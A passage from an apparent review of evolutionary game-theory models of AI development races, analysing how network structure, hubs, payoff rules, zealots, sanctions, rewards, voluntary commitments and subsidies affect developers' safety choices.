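Barabási and Albert used the bottom left network to show that growth alone does not produce a power law. The bottom right network comes from *Growing Small-World Networks Generated by Attaching to Edges*. It differs from the DMS model only in that no link can be chosen twice. A developer arrives with two unused links and gains a new one whenever a newcomer uses one of them. It therefore always has two unused links, however many rivals it has, so hubs have no advantage in attracting newcomers.

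All four networks have an average degree of about 4. The two without large hubs have the same degree distribution, (1/3)·(2/3)^(k−2), and among 1,000 developers their largest degree is only about 20. Clustering in the bottom right network is 0.65, close to the 0.74 of DMS. Comparing the rows would therefore show the effect of hubs, and comparing the columns would show the effect of triangles, including any longer paths that come with them. Comparing all four would also show whether triangles help only when there are hubs, which cannot be determined from the BA and DMS networks alone.

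## How the network changes safety in the race

In short races, scale-free networks made the simulated developers safer, while square lattices hardly changed their behaviour. *AI Development Race Can Be Mediated on Heterogeneous Networks* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the network study, therefore concluded that a network reduces the need for regulation only if some developers have many more rivals than others. In long races, scale-free networks encouraged risk-taking, usually where it was best for everyone but sometimes where it was not.

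| Network | Short races | Long races |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | As the algebra predicts | As the algebra predicts |
| Lattices, 4 or 8 neighbours | Slightly safer at the top of the dilemma zone | Almost no change |
| BA | Safer in much of the dilemma zone | More risk-taking, mostly where it is best for all |
| DMS | As BA, but more strongly | As BA, but more strongly |
| BA and DMS, payoffs divided by number of links | Close to the lattices | Close to the lattices, with some extra risk-taking where safety is better |

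### Lattices

On a lattice, the zone boundaries stayed almost the same as those calculated for a well-mixed population, whether developers had four rivals or eight. Cimpeanu and colleagues report a little safe conduct near the top of the dilemma zone, where the well-mixed population had none. They show one such run, with p_r = 0.74 and the other short-race values unchanged. Most runs soon ended with all developers playing the same strategy, but in this one the population drifted slowly from nearly everyone playing one strategy to nearly everyone playing the other.

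The shape of the border between safe and unsafe areas could explain such runs. On a straight border, a safe developer has three safe rivals and one unsafe rival and earns 154.8, while the unsafe developer opposite earns 99. On a ragged border, where each developer has two safe and two unsafe rivals, the safe developer earns 105.6 and the unsafe one 118.4. Safe areas therefore grow along straight borders and shrink along ragged ones. At p_r = 0.5, unsafe developers earn more on both kinds of border, so safe areas shrink everywhere.

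### Scale-free networks in short races

With s = 1.5, the dilemma zone covers risks between 0.33 and 0.78, and in a well-mixed population the unsafe strategy usually takes over throughout this range. On both scale-free networks, Cimpeanu and colleagues found safe developers at many levels of risk where the well-mixed population and the lattices had none. Safety improved most in the upper part of the zone, and at risks of 0.65 and 0.78 hubs were clearly safer than the other developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues still recommend regulation in the lower part, where the networks did not improve safety enough.

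Clustering strengthened the effect. At risks of 0.5 and 0.65, developers on the DMS network, which has many triangles, were clearly safer than those on the BA network.

The compliance and innovation zones followed the same trends as before. In the innovation zone, hubs no longer leaned towards safety but led the move to risk-taking, which is best for all developers there.

Populations on the more unequal networks also took longer to settle. Cimpeanu and colleagues set this aside because it does not affect the final state, but it matters for interpreting the result because developers in the model change strategy only between races. If a population needs a hundred generations to settle, each developer has run at least a hundred races by then, so an industry with one decisive race ahead of it would never reach that final state.

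### How a hub spreads safety

The payoffs in the short race with p_r = 0.5 show how hubs can affect safety. Two safe developers racing each other earn 51 each, and two unsafe ones earn 38.25 each. When a safe developer races an unsafe one, the safe developer earns 1.8 and the unsafe one earns 75.6.

A safe hub with ten neighbours, four of them safe, earns 4 × 51 + 6 × 1.8 = 214.8. An unsafe neighbour whose only rivals are the hub and another safe developer earns 2 × 75.6 = 151.2. When this neighbour compares itself with the hub, it is practically certain to copy the hub's safe strategy.

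After copying the hub's safe behaviour, the neighbour earns 51 from each of its two races, or 102 in total, a third less than before. It copied the hub because the hub earned more in total, but the hub did so by being in more races, not by being safe. The hub gains 49.2 from the change, which makes its remaining unsafe neighbours more likely to copy it. If they all do, the hub earns 510.

Neighbours also copy an unsafe hub in the same situation, which reduces its income. With ten safe neighbours, the hub earns 756, far more than any safe hub of its size, but it loses 37.35 for each neighbour that becomes unsafe. Once all ten are unsafe, it earns 382.5. If it then compares itself with a safe hub that earns 510, it will become safe, and its neighbours can follow.

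The safe hub wins this comparison only if enough neighbours have copied each hub beforehand. Suppose that two hubs of equal size play different strategies and that a share x of each hub's neighbours play the same strategy as the hub. Leaving out the small market earnings, the safe hub earns more if

x > 2s(1 − p_r) / (1 + s(1 − p_r)).

With s = 1.5, this gives:

| Risk p_r | Share of neighbours that must match their hub |
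|---|---|
| 0.40 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 86% |
| 0.65 | 69% |
| 0.78 | 50% |

The share of neighbours that must copy a safe hub for safety to spread is 100% at a risk of 0.33, below which safety is no longer best for all. It falls to 50% at the upper end of the dilemma zone, where safety becomes risk-dominant. In a well-mixed population with an even mix of strategies, each developer matches about half its rivals, so safety has to be risk-dominant to spread. Hubs can spread safety at lower risks because their neighbours copy them. At a risk of 0.40, however, a few neighbours that don't copy the safe hub are enough to prevent this. This fits the simulations, in which the network helped most at high risks and least at low ones.

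Triangles may help because they keep a hub's imitators linked to one another. On a DMS network, a newcomer's two rivals also compete with each other. If one is a safe hub, the other can copy it too, and the newcomer then earns 102. On a BA network, the newcomer's second rival usually has no link to the hub. If that rival stays unsafe, the newcomer earns only 52.8 after turning safe, while the rival may earn 151.2, which could lead the newcomer to copy it and become unsafe again. DMS networks would then come closer to the shares in the table, although their longer paths could also explain some of the difference.

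### Long races

In the journal version of their study, Cimpeanu and colleagues compare the networks at different risks in a race of a million rounds with p_fo = 0.6. At this level of monitoring, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one against either a safe or an unsafe rival, even if disasters never happen. A well-mixed population therefore becomes safe at every risk. Below a risk of about 0.22, developers face the reversed dilemma, in which all would earn more if all were unsafe.

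More developers were unsafe on scale-free networks. Most of the extra risk-taking occurred where it was best for all, but some occurred at higher risk levels, where safety would have been better. Triangles of connected developers strengthened both effects. Hubs favoured risk-taking in long races, whether or not it was best for all.

The useful part of this result has the same explanation as in short races. With p_r = 0.1, the payoffs are:

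| Own strategy | Rival plays AS | Rival plays AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | 1.005 | 2.04 |
| AU | 0.88 | 1.16 |

A hub with ten links earns 10.05 when it and all its neighbours are safe, and 11.6 when they are all unsafe. Its two-link neighbours earn at most 4.08, so they usually copy the hub, whether it is safe or unsafe. Once they have, an unsafe hub earns more than a safe hub of the same size, so risk-taking can spread even though playing safe earns more against both safe and unsafe rivals.

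At p_r = 0.3, an unsafe hub with unsafe neighbours earns 0.90 per race and a safe hub with safe neighbours earns 1.005, so the same process should favour safety. But hubs differ far more in their number of links than the strategies differ in payoff per race. An unsafe hub with 60 links earns 54 in total, while a safe one with 20 links earns about 20. If the smaller hub compares itself with the larger, it will switch to unsafe play even though safety earns more per race.

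In short races too, a hub's number of neighbours can affect its payoff more than its strategy does. At p_r = 0.5, an unsafe hub with 60 unsafe neighbours earns 2,295, and a safe hub with 20 safe neighbours earns 1,020. Which strategy wins may therefore depend partly on the strategies the largest hubs started with.

### Hubs that seldom change

Few neighbours earn enough to make a large hub switch strategy. In the short race at p_r = 0.5, a safe hub with 60 links earns 1,584 when half its neighbours are safe. An unsafe developer facing the same mix earns an average of 56.9 per race, so it would need about 28 links to earn as much. Only about one developer in a hundred has that many, and comparison with any of the others would give the hub no reason to switch.

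About half the hubs start out safe. If hubs seldom change strategy, they will look safer than average when the rest of the population is becoming unsafe, as in most short races, and less safe than average when the rest is becoming safe, as in the long races with p_fo = 0.6. The simulations show both patterns. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe diversity as "an equalizer" that reduces the advantage of unsafe developers. An equalizer would help in the short dilemma and in the long reversed one, but do harm in long races where safety is better, which is roughly what they found.

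Hubs' slowness to change strategy cannot fully explain the network's effect on safety. At high risks in the short dilemma zone, hubs switched from unsafe to safe conduct and led the rest of the population to do the same. In the innovation zone, they moved from safe to unsafe conduct. Triangles also made a difference, since results differed between BA and DMS networks, which have hubs of similar size but different numbers of triangles.

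Changing the starting mixture would show how much each explanation contributes. If runs that started with 20% of the hubs safe ended much less safely than runs that started with 80%, the network would mainly be preserving the hubs' initial behavior. A regulator would then need to know how the largest firms behave today before concluding that their industry doesn't need a rule.

### Dividing payoffs by the number of links

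In the worked example, neighbours copy the safe hub because they compare total payoffs. If each developer divides its total by its number of links, the hub earns 214.8/10 = 21.5 and the unsafe neighbour earns 151.2/2 = 75.6. The neighbour then no longer copies the hub, and the hub becomes unsafe when it compares itself with the neighbour.

Even a hub that has converted all but one of its neighbours to safety can then turn unsafe. It averages 46.1 per race, while its one unsafe neighbour, which has two safe rivals, earns 75.6. Under this rule, having many links only gives the hub more neighbours whose unsafe behaviour it could copy.

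When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided payoffs in this way on scale-free networks, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. Short races resembled those on lattices, with slight improvements in the dilemma zone. In some long races where safety would have been better, scale-free networks produced more unsafe conduct than either lattices or the well-mixed population.

Copying mistakes could account for some of the extra unsafe conduct in long races, where average payoffs differ by about 1 or less. They cannot explain the result in short races, because a gap of 54 per race, as in the example, still makes imitation almost free of error. The loss of safety in short races shows that unequal numbers of rivals make a race safer only if developers also treat a hub's larger total payoff as evidence that its strategy works.

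### The earlier dispute over cooperation

Researchers had already debated the effect of networks in simpler games. In 2005 Francisco Santos, later a co-author of the race study, and Jorge Pacheco simulated the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game on scale-free networks. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* reports that cooperation became dominant in their simulations over the entire range of parameters in both games. The claim was striking because lattices help cooperation only under some conditions and, as Hauert and Doebeli had reported a year earlier, often reduce it in the snowdrift game. *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* credits Santos and Pacheco with identifying the prominent role of hubs in sustaining cooperation.

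The objections concerned the rules for how players earned payoffs and copied strategies. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* examined the prisoner's dilemma on Barabási–Albert (BA) networks and found that the results depended strongly on the game's dynamics, which could make the network less important.

Most of the earlier simulations used payoffs that were positive on balance, so players with many links earned a lot by playing often. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda subtracted a participation cost from players' payoffs for each game and found that even a fairly small one removed the advantage of unequal networks. Well-connected players then earned less than others, and players with few contacts guided the population's behaviour instead.

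The charge has no effect when all players have the same number of links, because it lowers every payoff by the same amount and so preserves the differences between them. It would therefore not change the race on a lattice, but could change it on a scale-free network.

In the worked example, suppose that each race costs a developer 8 to enter, about a sixth of what two safe developers each earn. The safe hub enters ten races and keeps 134.8. Its unsafe neighbour enters two and keeps 135.2, so it no longer has a reason to copy the hub. But if the hub has already converted its other neighbours, the entry cost would have to reach about 39 before the last unsafe neighbour earned as much as the hub. A modest cost could therefore prevent safety from spreading but do little to reverse it once it had spread.

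Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that dividing payoffs by the number of links could represent the cost of maintaining those links. This is a much harsher assumption than Masuda's charge. With a charge of 5 per race, the hub in the example would still be ahead by 164.8 to 141.2. Dividing by the number of links puts it behind by 54 per race, no matter how little the links cost to maintain.

A long race with p_r = 0.1 and p_fo = 0.5 is itself a snowdrift game, because each developer does best by playing the opposite of its rival. Two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so the unsafe developer corresponds to the driver who shovels, and the safe one to the driver who benefits by waiting. If a lattice reduces shovelling, it should also reduce useful risk-taking in the race. But lattices changed little in the race simulations, so any such effect must be small or confined to a narrow range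 of risks.

### Which payoff rule suits firms

Using total payoff is partly realistic as a model of how firms learn from each other. Outsiders can see a large company's revenue more easily than its return on a single product. A company that sells in ten markets also has more money, staff and publicity than one that sells in two. Smaller firms may copy its methods because it is large, which is also how hubs influence others in the simulations.

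A firm that wants to know whether precautions pay should compare itself with companies of its own size, or at least allow for size. A supermarket can earn more than a bakery because it is larger, so its profits don't give the bakery a reason to bake worse bread. Investors make a similar adjustment when they judge a company by its return on capital. For firms that compare themselves this way, dividing a firm's total payoff by its number of races is more realistic.

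The choice also depends on whether a hub can run ten races as well as a small developer runs two. In the simulations, a hub advances at full speed in every race and has only the ordinary safety cost. A real company would have to add engineers and computers or divide the ones it has among more races, which would slow its progress in each. Neither payoff rule accounts for this slowdown, but a simple total exaggerates the hub's success more than the other rule does.

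Adding up a developer's payoffs against each rival makes least sense if all developers are racing for the same prize. A hub that beats ten safe rivals to a single goal would win one prize of 10,000, but in the simulations it receives ten. The simulations therefore fit a company competing in ten separate markets better than one in a single race to build a general-purpose AI system, which is the case the studies' titles suggest.

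Real firms probably fall somewhere between comparing total payoffs and comparing averages. In the worked example, the unsafe neighbour earns 3.5 times as much per race as the safe hub, so it will tend to copy the hub only if the hub's ten races count for at least 3.5 times as much as the neighbour's two. They count for five times as much if firms compare totals, and the same if firms compare averages. Once the hub's other neighbours have copied it, a factor of about 1.7 is enough. Scale-free networks might therefore still help if firms adjusted only partly for the number of races, but the effect would start later or require more firms to be safe at the outset.

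Better information could help individual firms while working against their regulator. If a safety authority published accident rates and returns per product, developers could compare safe and unsafe conduct more accurately. In the model's dilemma zone, this would encourage them to cut corners, because unsafe conduct earns each of them more. It would also correct their mistaken admiration for a safe hub, which protects the group by leading them to copy its safe conduct.

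### Attack and defence on computer networks

The effect of network structure varies across other games. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Technology Adoption Coordination and the Application of Commitment* (2023), a Teesside University thesis, commitments helped players coordinate on a technology in both well-mixed and structured populations, and changing the network made little difference to the outcome.

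*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In its game, each agent decides whether to attack others and whether to defend itself, which gives four strategies. An attack costs c_a and brings a benefit b_a if it succeeds, and a defence blocks it with probability p_d. Attacking a defended opponent has a positive expected payoff only if b_a·(1 − p_d) is greater than c_a. Both agents in a pair play attacker and defender, and each agent's payoff is the average over the two roles.

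In the well-mixed population, attacking and defensive strategies were both common over a wide range of attack costs and defence qualities, and the balance between them changed gradually. On a square lattice with four neighbours, the transitions were sharp, and agents that defended themselves without attacking dominated much more of the range. Bashir and colleagues show maps of the lattice in which groups of defenders grow and attackers survive only along the edges. They attribute the improvement to network reciprocity, in which cooperative players protect each other by forming clusters.

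The two populations in the cybersecurity study differ in more than their links, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the race, where lattices changed almost nothing. The well-mixed population has 100 agents, which compare average payoffs, while the lattice has 10,000 agents, which compare total payoffs over four neighbours. The well-mixed runs last 300 updates per agent (30,000 in total), while the lattice runs last 30,000 per agent.

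Population size alone could produce the sharper transitions. Take b_a = 1, c_a = 0.5 and p_d = 0.6, with the values that Bashir and colleagues use for the rest of the game in their main comparison. An attack on a defended opponent loses 0.1, or 0.05 after averaging over the two roles. If all agents defend themselves and differ only in whether they attack, the formula for fixation probabilities gives these long-run shares of time with β = 0.1:

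| Well-mixed population | Nobody attacks | Everybody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents | 61% | 39% |
| 10,000 agents | Practically 100% | Practically 0% |

With 100 agents and such weak selection, the population keeps returning to a losing strategy by chance. With 10,000 agents this almost never happens, even though every agent still meets every other and no clusters can form. On the lattice, selection becomes stronger again when agents compare total payoffs.

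The spatial maps don't establish whether the network changes safety either. In one set, b_a is 0.7 and p_d is 0.5, so an attack on a defended opponent gains 0.15 when it costs 0.2, loses 0.05 when it costs 0.4, and loses 0.35 when it costs 0.7. Attackers persisted at the lowest cost and gave way at the higher ones, which one could have predicted from the payoffs of a single encounter, without any network. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that network structure doesn't change the cost at which attackers give way, and say that it changes how quickly the population reaches the defensive state.

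There is also a theoretical reason to expect the boundary not to move. Among agents that defend themselves, one that refrains from a profitable attack gives up a gain and spares its opponent a loss. This is like cooperation in the simple game where one player gives something up to benefit another. A lattice does not help that kind of cooperation when selection is weak and players copy by comparing themselves with one neighbour. A simulation of a well-mixed population of 10,000 agents, with the same number of updates per agent and β raised fourfold to match the lattice totals, would show whether clusters make any difference.

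Bashir and colleagues leave scale-free networks to future work. Hubs might behave differently in this game because payoffs can be negative. With the values in the example, two agents that attack each other lose 0.15 each despite their defences, while two that refrain gain 0.3 each. A hub at peace with 60 neighbours would gain 18, and others would tend to copy it. A hub surrounded by 60 attackers would lose 9 if it attacked them all, and would tend to copy a neighbour that lost less. In the short race of the worked example, by contrast, a hub earns more than its small neighbours even when all of them are unsafe.

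## Simulating different forms of regulation

In the basic race game, a regulator can change only p_fo, the probability of discovering unsafe conduct in a round. Changing it has almost no effect in short races, because an exposed developer loses one round's sales and can still win the prize. In the worked example with p_r = 0.5, a fine would have to take about 37 per round from an unsafe developer before SAFE earned more against every kind of rival, while the whole market is worth only 4 per round. Over the 67 rounds of the race, the fine would total nearly a quarter of the prize.

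Stronger forms of regulation act on developers' speed, their choice of strategy, or the regulator's own incentives. Only some of the simulations use networks, and some of them use a game other than the race.

| Instrument | How it enters the model | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Higher p_fo | Well-mixed and networked |
| Strict rule for chosen developers | Agents fixed to SAFE | Well-mixed and networked |
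| Sanction | Lower speed for unsafe developers | Well-mixed |
| Reward | Higher speed for safe developers | Well-mixed |
| Voluntary commitment | Promise before the race, with a sanction for breaking it | Well-mixed |
| Subsidy | Sum added to a cooperator's payoff | Networked, but in a prisoner's dilemma |
| Enforcement agencies | Regulators that copy one another | Well-mixed, without a race |

### Developers fixed to SAFE

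A safety zealot can represent a firm with strong convictions or one that always complies because a regulator watches it closely. On BA and DMS networks, Cimpeanu and colleagues converted developers into zealots in order of degree, from the largest hub down through the medium-degree developers, until they had converted the best-connected 10%. They never reached the low-degree class, which contains most of the population. The top 10% on these networks are the developers with about seven or more links. They hold more than a third of all link ends, so a rule for them has a broader reach than their number suggests.

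In the short race with p_r = 0.5, which lies in the dilemma zone, safety rose sharply across the network as the hubs became zealots. It rose by a smaller amount when the best-connected medium-degree developers also became zealots, and then levelled off. The effect was stronger on DMS networks. At p_r = 0.1, in the innovation zone, zealots do harm because risk-taking is better for everyone. Risk-taking declined much more gradually there, and the developers that were free to choose mostly kept taking risks.

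The hubs' payoffs may explain this result. Once its neighbours have copied it, a safe hub earns 51 per race at either level of risk, while an unsafe hub earns 38.25 at p_r = 0.5 and 68.85 at p_r = 0.1. Between two hubs of similar size, the safe one is therefore more successful at p_r = 0.5 and the unsafe one at p_r = 0.1. This helps a regulator that does not know the risk, but the evidence covers only one level of risk in each zone. The benefit could be much smaller near the bottom of the dilemma zone, where the two kinds of hub earn almost the same.

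Cimpeanu and colleagues also converted the same top 10% in reverse order, from medium-degree developers up to the largest hubs. Safety no longer rose sharply after the first few conversions. The gain in the original experiment therefore depended on which developers became zealots, not only on how many.

### Extra help for zealots

In another experiment on DMS networks, Cimpeanu and colleagues turned a random 10% of the hubs into zealots and either "funded" them, by adding 10 million to their payoffs, or "accelerated" them, by adding sB/W with s = 2, which is 200 in the short race. By the study's definition of a hub, a network of this size has about nine, so 10% is roughly one developer.

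The improvement was very slight. At the start of a run with p_r = 0.5, a safe hub with 60 links already earns about 1,584, while a neighbour with two links can earn at most 151. The neighbour is almost certain to copy the hub with or without the grant. A developer two steps away never compares itself with the hub, so the grant cannot directly affect its choice.

Funding helped more when the risk was low. This makes sense because, at p_r = 0.1, a zealot with 60 unsafe neighbours earns only 108, while a neighbour with two links whose other rival is also unsafe earns 205. Without a grant, that neighbour would have had little reason to copy the zealot. Cimpeanu and colleagues report that acceleration worked better than funding at high risk, which is harder to explain because both add to the payoff and the accelerated zealot gets far less. They show typical runs, so the difference may be due to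 chance.

The accelerated zealots also lack the main advantage of speed, which is reaching the prize first. A safe developer that really advanced two steps per round would beat an unsafe one that advanced 1.5, but in the simulation the zealot's payoff rises while its rivals keep their prizes. A subsidy that made safe development faster might therefore do much more than this experiment suggests.

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude from these runs that targeting a very small minority of influential developers does not entirely remove the race tensions. In the main text, they write that a small, well-connected minority can mitigate the tensions in nearly all cases. These statements are compatible because the first is based on about one zealot and the second on as many as 100, but someone who read only the second might expect too much from regulating one or two firms.

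### One zealot in a long race

For long races, Cimpeanu and colleagues made the largest hub a zealot by fixing it to SAFE. The hub was only 0.1% of the population, but all developers became safe in most runs.

With p_fo = 0.6, a zealot earns 2.04 from each unsafe rival, because it takes over the customers of any that the regulator exposes. With 80 unsafe rivals, it earns 163, while an unsafe hub with the same number of unsafe rivals earns 93 at p_r = 0.1 and 72 at p_r = 0.3. Few developers can match the zealot's total, so its neighbours copy it. Without mutation, a population that has become entirely safe stays safe.

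At p_r = 0.3 this outcome is desirable because developers earn 12% more when all are safe than when all are unsafe, but at p_r = 0.1 they earn 13% less. A regulator that fixed the largest hub without knowing the risk could therefore do about as much harm as good, at least by the model's measure of developers' earnings. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that conditionally safe strategies might prevent the harm, but did not simulate these strategies.

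Since large hubs rarely change strategy, an ordinary hub that starts safe might have much the same effect as a zealot. Comparing runs in which the largest hub started safe with runs in which it started unsafe would show how much a zealot's permanent commitment adds.

### Zealots without a network

Cimpeanu and colleagues turned 10% of the developers in well-mixed populations into zealots and found that this made very little difference to the conduct of the others. In the short race with p_r = 0.5, if the other 90 developers are all unsafe, a zealot's average payoff is 6.3 per race and an unsafe developer's is 42. The others have no reason to copy the zealot, because it takes part in no more races than they do and so cannot make up the difference.

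Zealots can change the outcome only when the race is already close to the compliance zone. They raise the initial share of safe developers from 50% to 55%, which lowers the zone's boundary by just over 0.01, a shift that could easily be too small to see in the charts.

Other models give fixed agents more influence. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo et al., 2026) describes models in which a small fraction of unconditional cooperators stabilises cooperation, but notes that the benefit depends on the intensity of selection.

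### Sanctions between developers

Zealots influence others only by example. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead models a well-mixed population of 100 developers in which safe developers can slow down unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate.

The punishing strategy, PS, always plays SAFE. After a round in which its rival played UNSAFE, it reduces the rival's speed by s_β and its own by s_α. If both lose the same amount, and that amount is less than s, the race lasts

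r = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

rounds. When the prize is large, PS is risk-dominant against AU if

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

For s = 1.5 and W = 100, this gives:

| Speed that each developer loses | PS risk-dominant above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1.125 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 or more | 0.33 |

The harshest sanction removes the whole dilemma zone, even though it slows the punisher as much as the offender. Neither developer then finishes the race, so the unsafe one never gets the prize. In most cooperation games, by contrast, punishment works only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender.

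Milder sanctions of this kind work by delaying the unsafe developer's win. If both developers lose 0.75, the unsafe one still wins everything, but it needs 132 rounds instead of 67, which cuts its prize per round by about half. The delay would hardly deter firms that cared about the total prize rather than the average per round, so this result depends on the same assumption that creates the innovation zone.

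Punishment is also hard to sustain. While everyone is safe, a developer that always plays SAFE but never punishes does just as well as PS, so it can gradually replace PS by chance. Unsafe developers then spread because their rivals do not punish them, until PS returns. This cycle can repeat.

### When sanctions go too far

A sanction that slows the punisher little and the offender a lot suppresses risk-taking even where risk-taking is best for all. For example, if a safe developer punishes an unsafe one, the sanction might slow the safe developer by 0.3 steps per round and the unsafe one by 1. The safe developer then advances 0.7 steps per round and the unsafe one 0.5, so the safe developer wins. It earns about 72 per round from the race, and the unsafe one earns less than 2.

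At p_r = 0.1, two unsafe developers earn about 69 each. Even a lone punisher earns slightly more, so others copy it. Once everyone is safe, each developer earns 51, about a quarter less than before. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They found it in the innovation zone when s_α was small and s_β large, the same conditions under which punishment worked best in the dilemma zone.

A regulator would have to know the level of risk before choosing how strong a sanction to use, because the same sanction helps at one level and harms at another.

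### Rewards

The rewarding strategy, RS, also plays SAFE. It increases the speed of a safe rival by s_β, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff, and gives up s_α of its own. It is risk-dominant against AU if

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s),

so it improves on plain safety only when the help is worth more than it costs. With s = 1.5, s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44.

Few developers keep giving rewards, because those that accept rewards without giving any do better. RS therefore stays rare, but it can still help safety spread, because it replaces unsafe developers and is then replaced by safe developers that give no rewards. Han and colleagues found that punishment was usually at least as good as reward in the dilemma zone. Reward did better only when it was costly to the giver and worth much more to the receiver. When they put both strategies in the same population,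 punishment prevailed.

Unlike punishment, rewards did not suppress useful risk-taking. Unsafe developers soon displaced the safe ones that had stopped giving help, which is the desired outcome in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known early to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

With the values above, however, two developers that reward each other both advance 2.5 steps per round, which is faster than unsafe development and carries no risk. Mutual help would then be better for everyone than risk-taking, even in the innovation zone. Rewards look harmless in that zone partly because Han and colleagues judge them against zones defined for developers that cannot help each other.

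They tested neither incentive on a network. Punishment might work better there, because a safe hub earns only 1.8 from each unsafe rival in the short race and so loses little by slowing that rival down. But many players could also copy a hub's excessive punishment, and only a simulation would show which effect is larger.

### Voluntary commitments

A regulator that does not know the risk could let developers choose whether to accept a rule. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this option for short races in a well-mixed population. Before a race, two developers can promise each other to play SAFE. The agreement holds only if both accept, and a developer that refuses can take risks without punishment.

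| Strategy | Willing to promise | With an agreement | Without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| AS-out | No | – | SAFE |
| AU-in | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| AU-out | No | – | UNSAFE |
| PS | Yes | SAFE; punishes a rival that breaks its promise | UNSAFE |

The scheme works because, as the last column shows, an unsafe developer that refuses to promise no longer faces a safe rival it can beat. In the worked example with p_r = 0.5, AU-out earns 38.25 against either PS or another AU-out, while two PS developers keep their promises and earn 51 each. PS therefore has the advantage. At p_r = 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 68.85 each, so AU-out has the advantage instead.

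If the promise costs nothing, PS gains the advantage over AU-out at exactly the level of risk above which safety is best for all. Developers can then find the better outcome by comparing their earnings, and the regulator does not have to estimate the risk. A rival's refusal to promise also warns a safe developer before the race starts, whereas a developer using the conditionally safe strategy CS finds out only after the first round, which is too late in a short race.

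In the simulations, AU-out was the most common strategy at low risk, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out at higher risks. Commitments greatly reduced the over-regulation that otherwise occurs when punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher. When punishment was inefficient, they also reduced unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when an outside institution, instead of the rival, slowed developers that broke a promise. When the institutional sanction applied to everyone, a weaker sanction caused less over-regulation but was also less effective in the dilemma zone.

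Developers can still cheat on the agreement. If a sanction reduces both developers' speeds by 1, the punisher stops, while the cheater continues at 0.5 and eventually wins. Some developers of type AU-in then survive, so the agreement needs a sanction that slows the cheater much more than the punisher.

More awkwardly, developers willing to be safe must skip precautions when a rival refuses to promise to be safe. PS does this even against AS-out, which would have been safe anyway. A safety-minded firm might not want to threaten this, and customers would suffer if it followed through. If it stayed safe instead, AU-out would earn 75.6 against it and could spread again.

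Han concludes in his 2023 overview that voluntary agreements can produce desirable outcomes "without any over-regulation whatsoever". That is too strong as a general claim. The simulations cover only short races, and "desirable" in them means best for the developers. If outsiders bear much of the harm, two developers may do well by refusing such agreements when society would prefer a rule.

The commitment model has no network either. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) studied a related game about technology adoption, in which firms do better if they choose different technologies, and found that prior agreements help them coordinate, both in pairs and in larger groups. But these firms want to coordinate and face no disaster, so their success is weak evidence about whether a hub would keep a promise to 60 competitors in a race.

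### Subsidies on scale-free networks

A government could also pay developers to be safe. *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023) tests such payments on BA and DMS networks, but in a prisoner's dilemma instead of the race. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.8 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. An outside investor adds θ to the payoff of selected cooperators.

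They compared three ways of choosing whom to pay:

- The investor pays all cooperators whenever their share of the population is at or below a threshold.
- The investor pays a cooperator when the share of cooperators among its neighbours is at or below a threshold.
- The investor pays only cooperators with enough links.

Small payments to many cooperators sometimes left the population with less cooperation than no payments at all. A cooperator with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour earns 1. A payment of 5 raises this to 6, which keeps it from copying a poorly connected defector that earns 3.6. But a defecting hub with ten cooperating neighbours earns 18, partly from cooperators that survive because of the payments, so others still copy it. Cimpeanu and colleagues observed cycles in which the investor's payments kept cooperators alive and defectors repeatedly exploited them. Some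 of these cycles eventually ended, but only after the investor had spent a great deal.

When players always copied their most successful neighbour, this happened mainly on BA networks. When they copied a random neighbour by the Fermi rule, it also happened on DMS networks. Still, the cheapest successful schemes cost at most a tenth as much on DMS networks, which have many triangles, as on BA networks. Small payments to the last few cooperators on a DMS network could be enough to start a recovery if players copied their most successful neighbour.

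Paying only hubs was less effective than the zealot experiments might suggest. It avoided the exploitation of cooperators under copy-the-best imitation, but the payments had to be very large to influence hubs, which have many other sources of income. Under the Fermi rule, the investor had to pay nearly all players to get a substantial improvement. Zealots stay safe without payment, but a regulator must find a way to make hubs comply as well as identify the right ones.

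The neighbourhood-based scheme was the most cost-effective under the Fermi rule when the investor wanted very high cooperation. It was also the scheme most likely to do harm when the investor set the payment or the threshold badly. It needs detailed information about who cooperates where, and the study does not include the cost of collecting it.

These findings should apply only partly to the race. All players update at the same time, and half of the study uses copy-the-best imitation, the combination behind the dispute between Nowak and May and their critics. More importantly, cooperation is always desirable in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas a subsidy for safety in the innovation zone would pay developers to do what is worse for all of them. Whether to pay hubs more also depends on the game. In a public goods game, players pay into a pool that grows by a factor r before they share it. *Optimal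 distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (2014) found that, in this game, rewarding well-connected players more works best when r is large.

### Regulators and users who adapt

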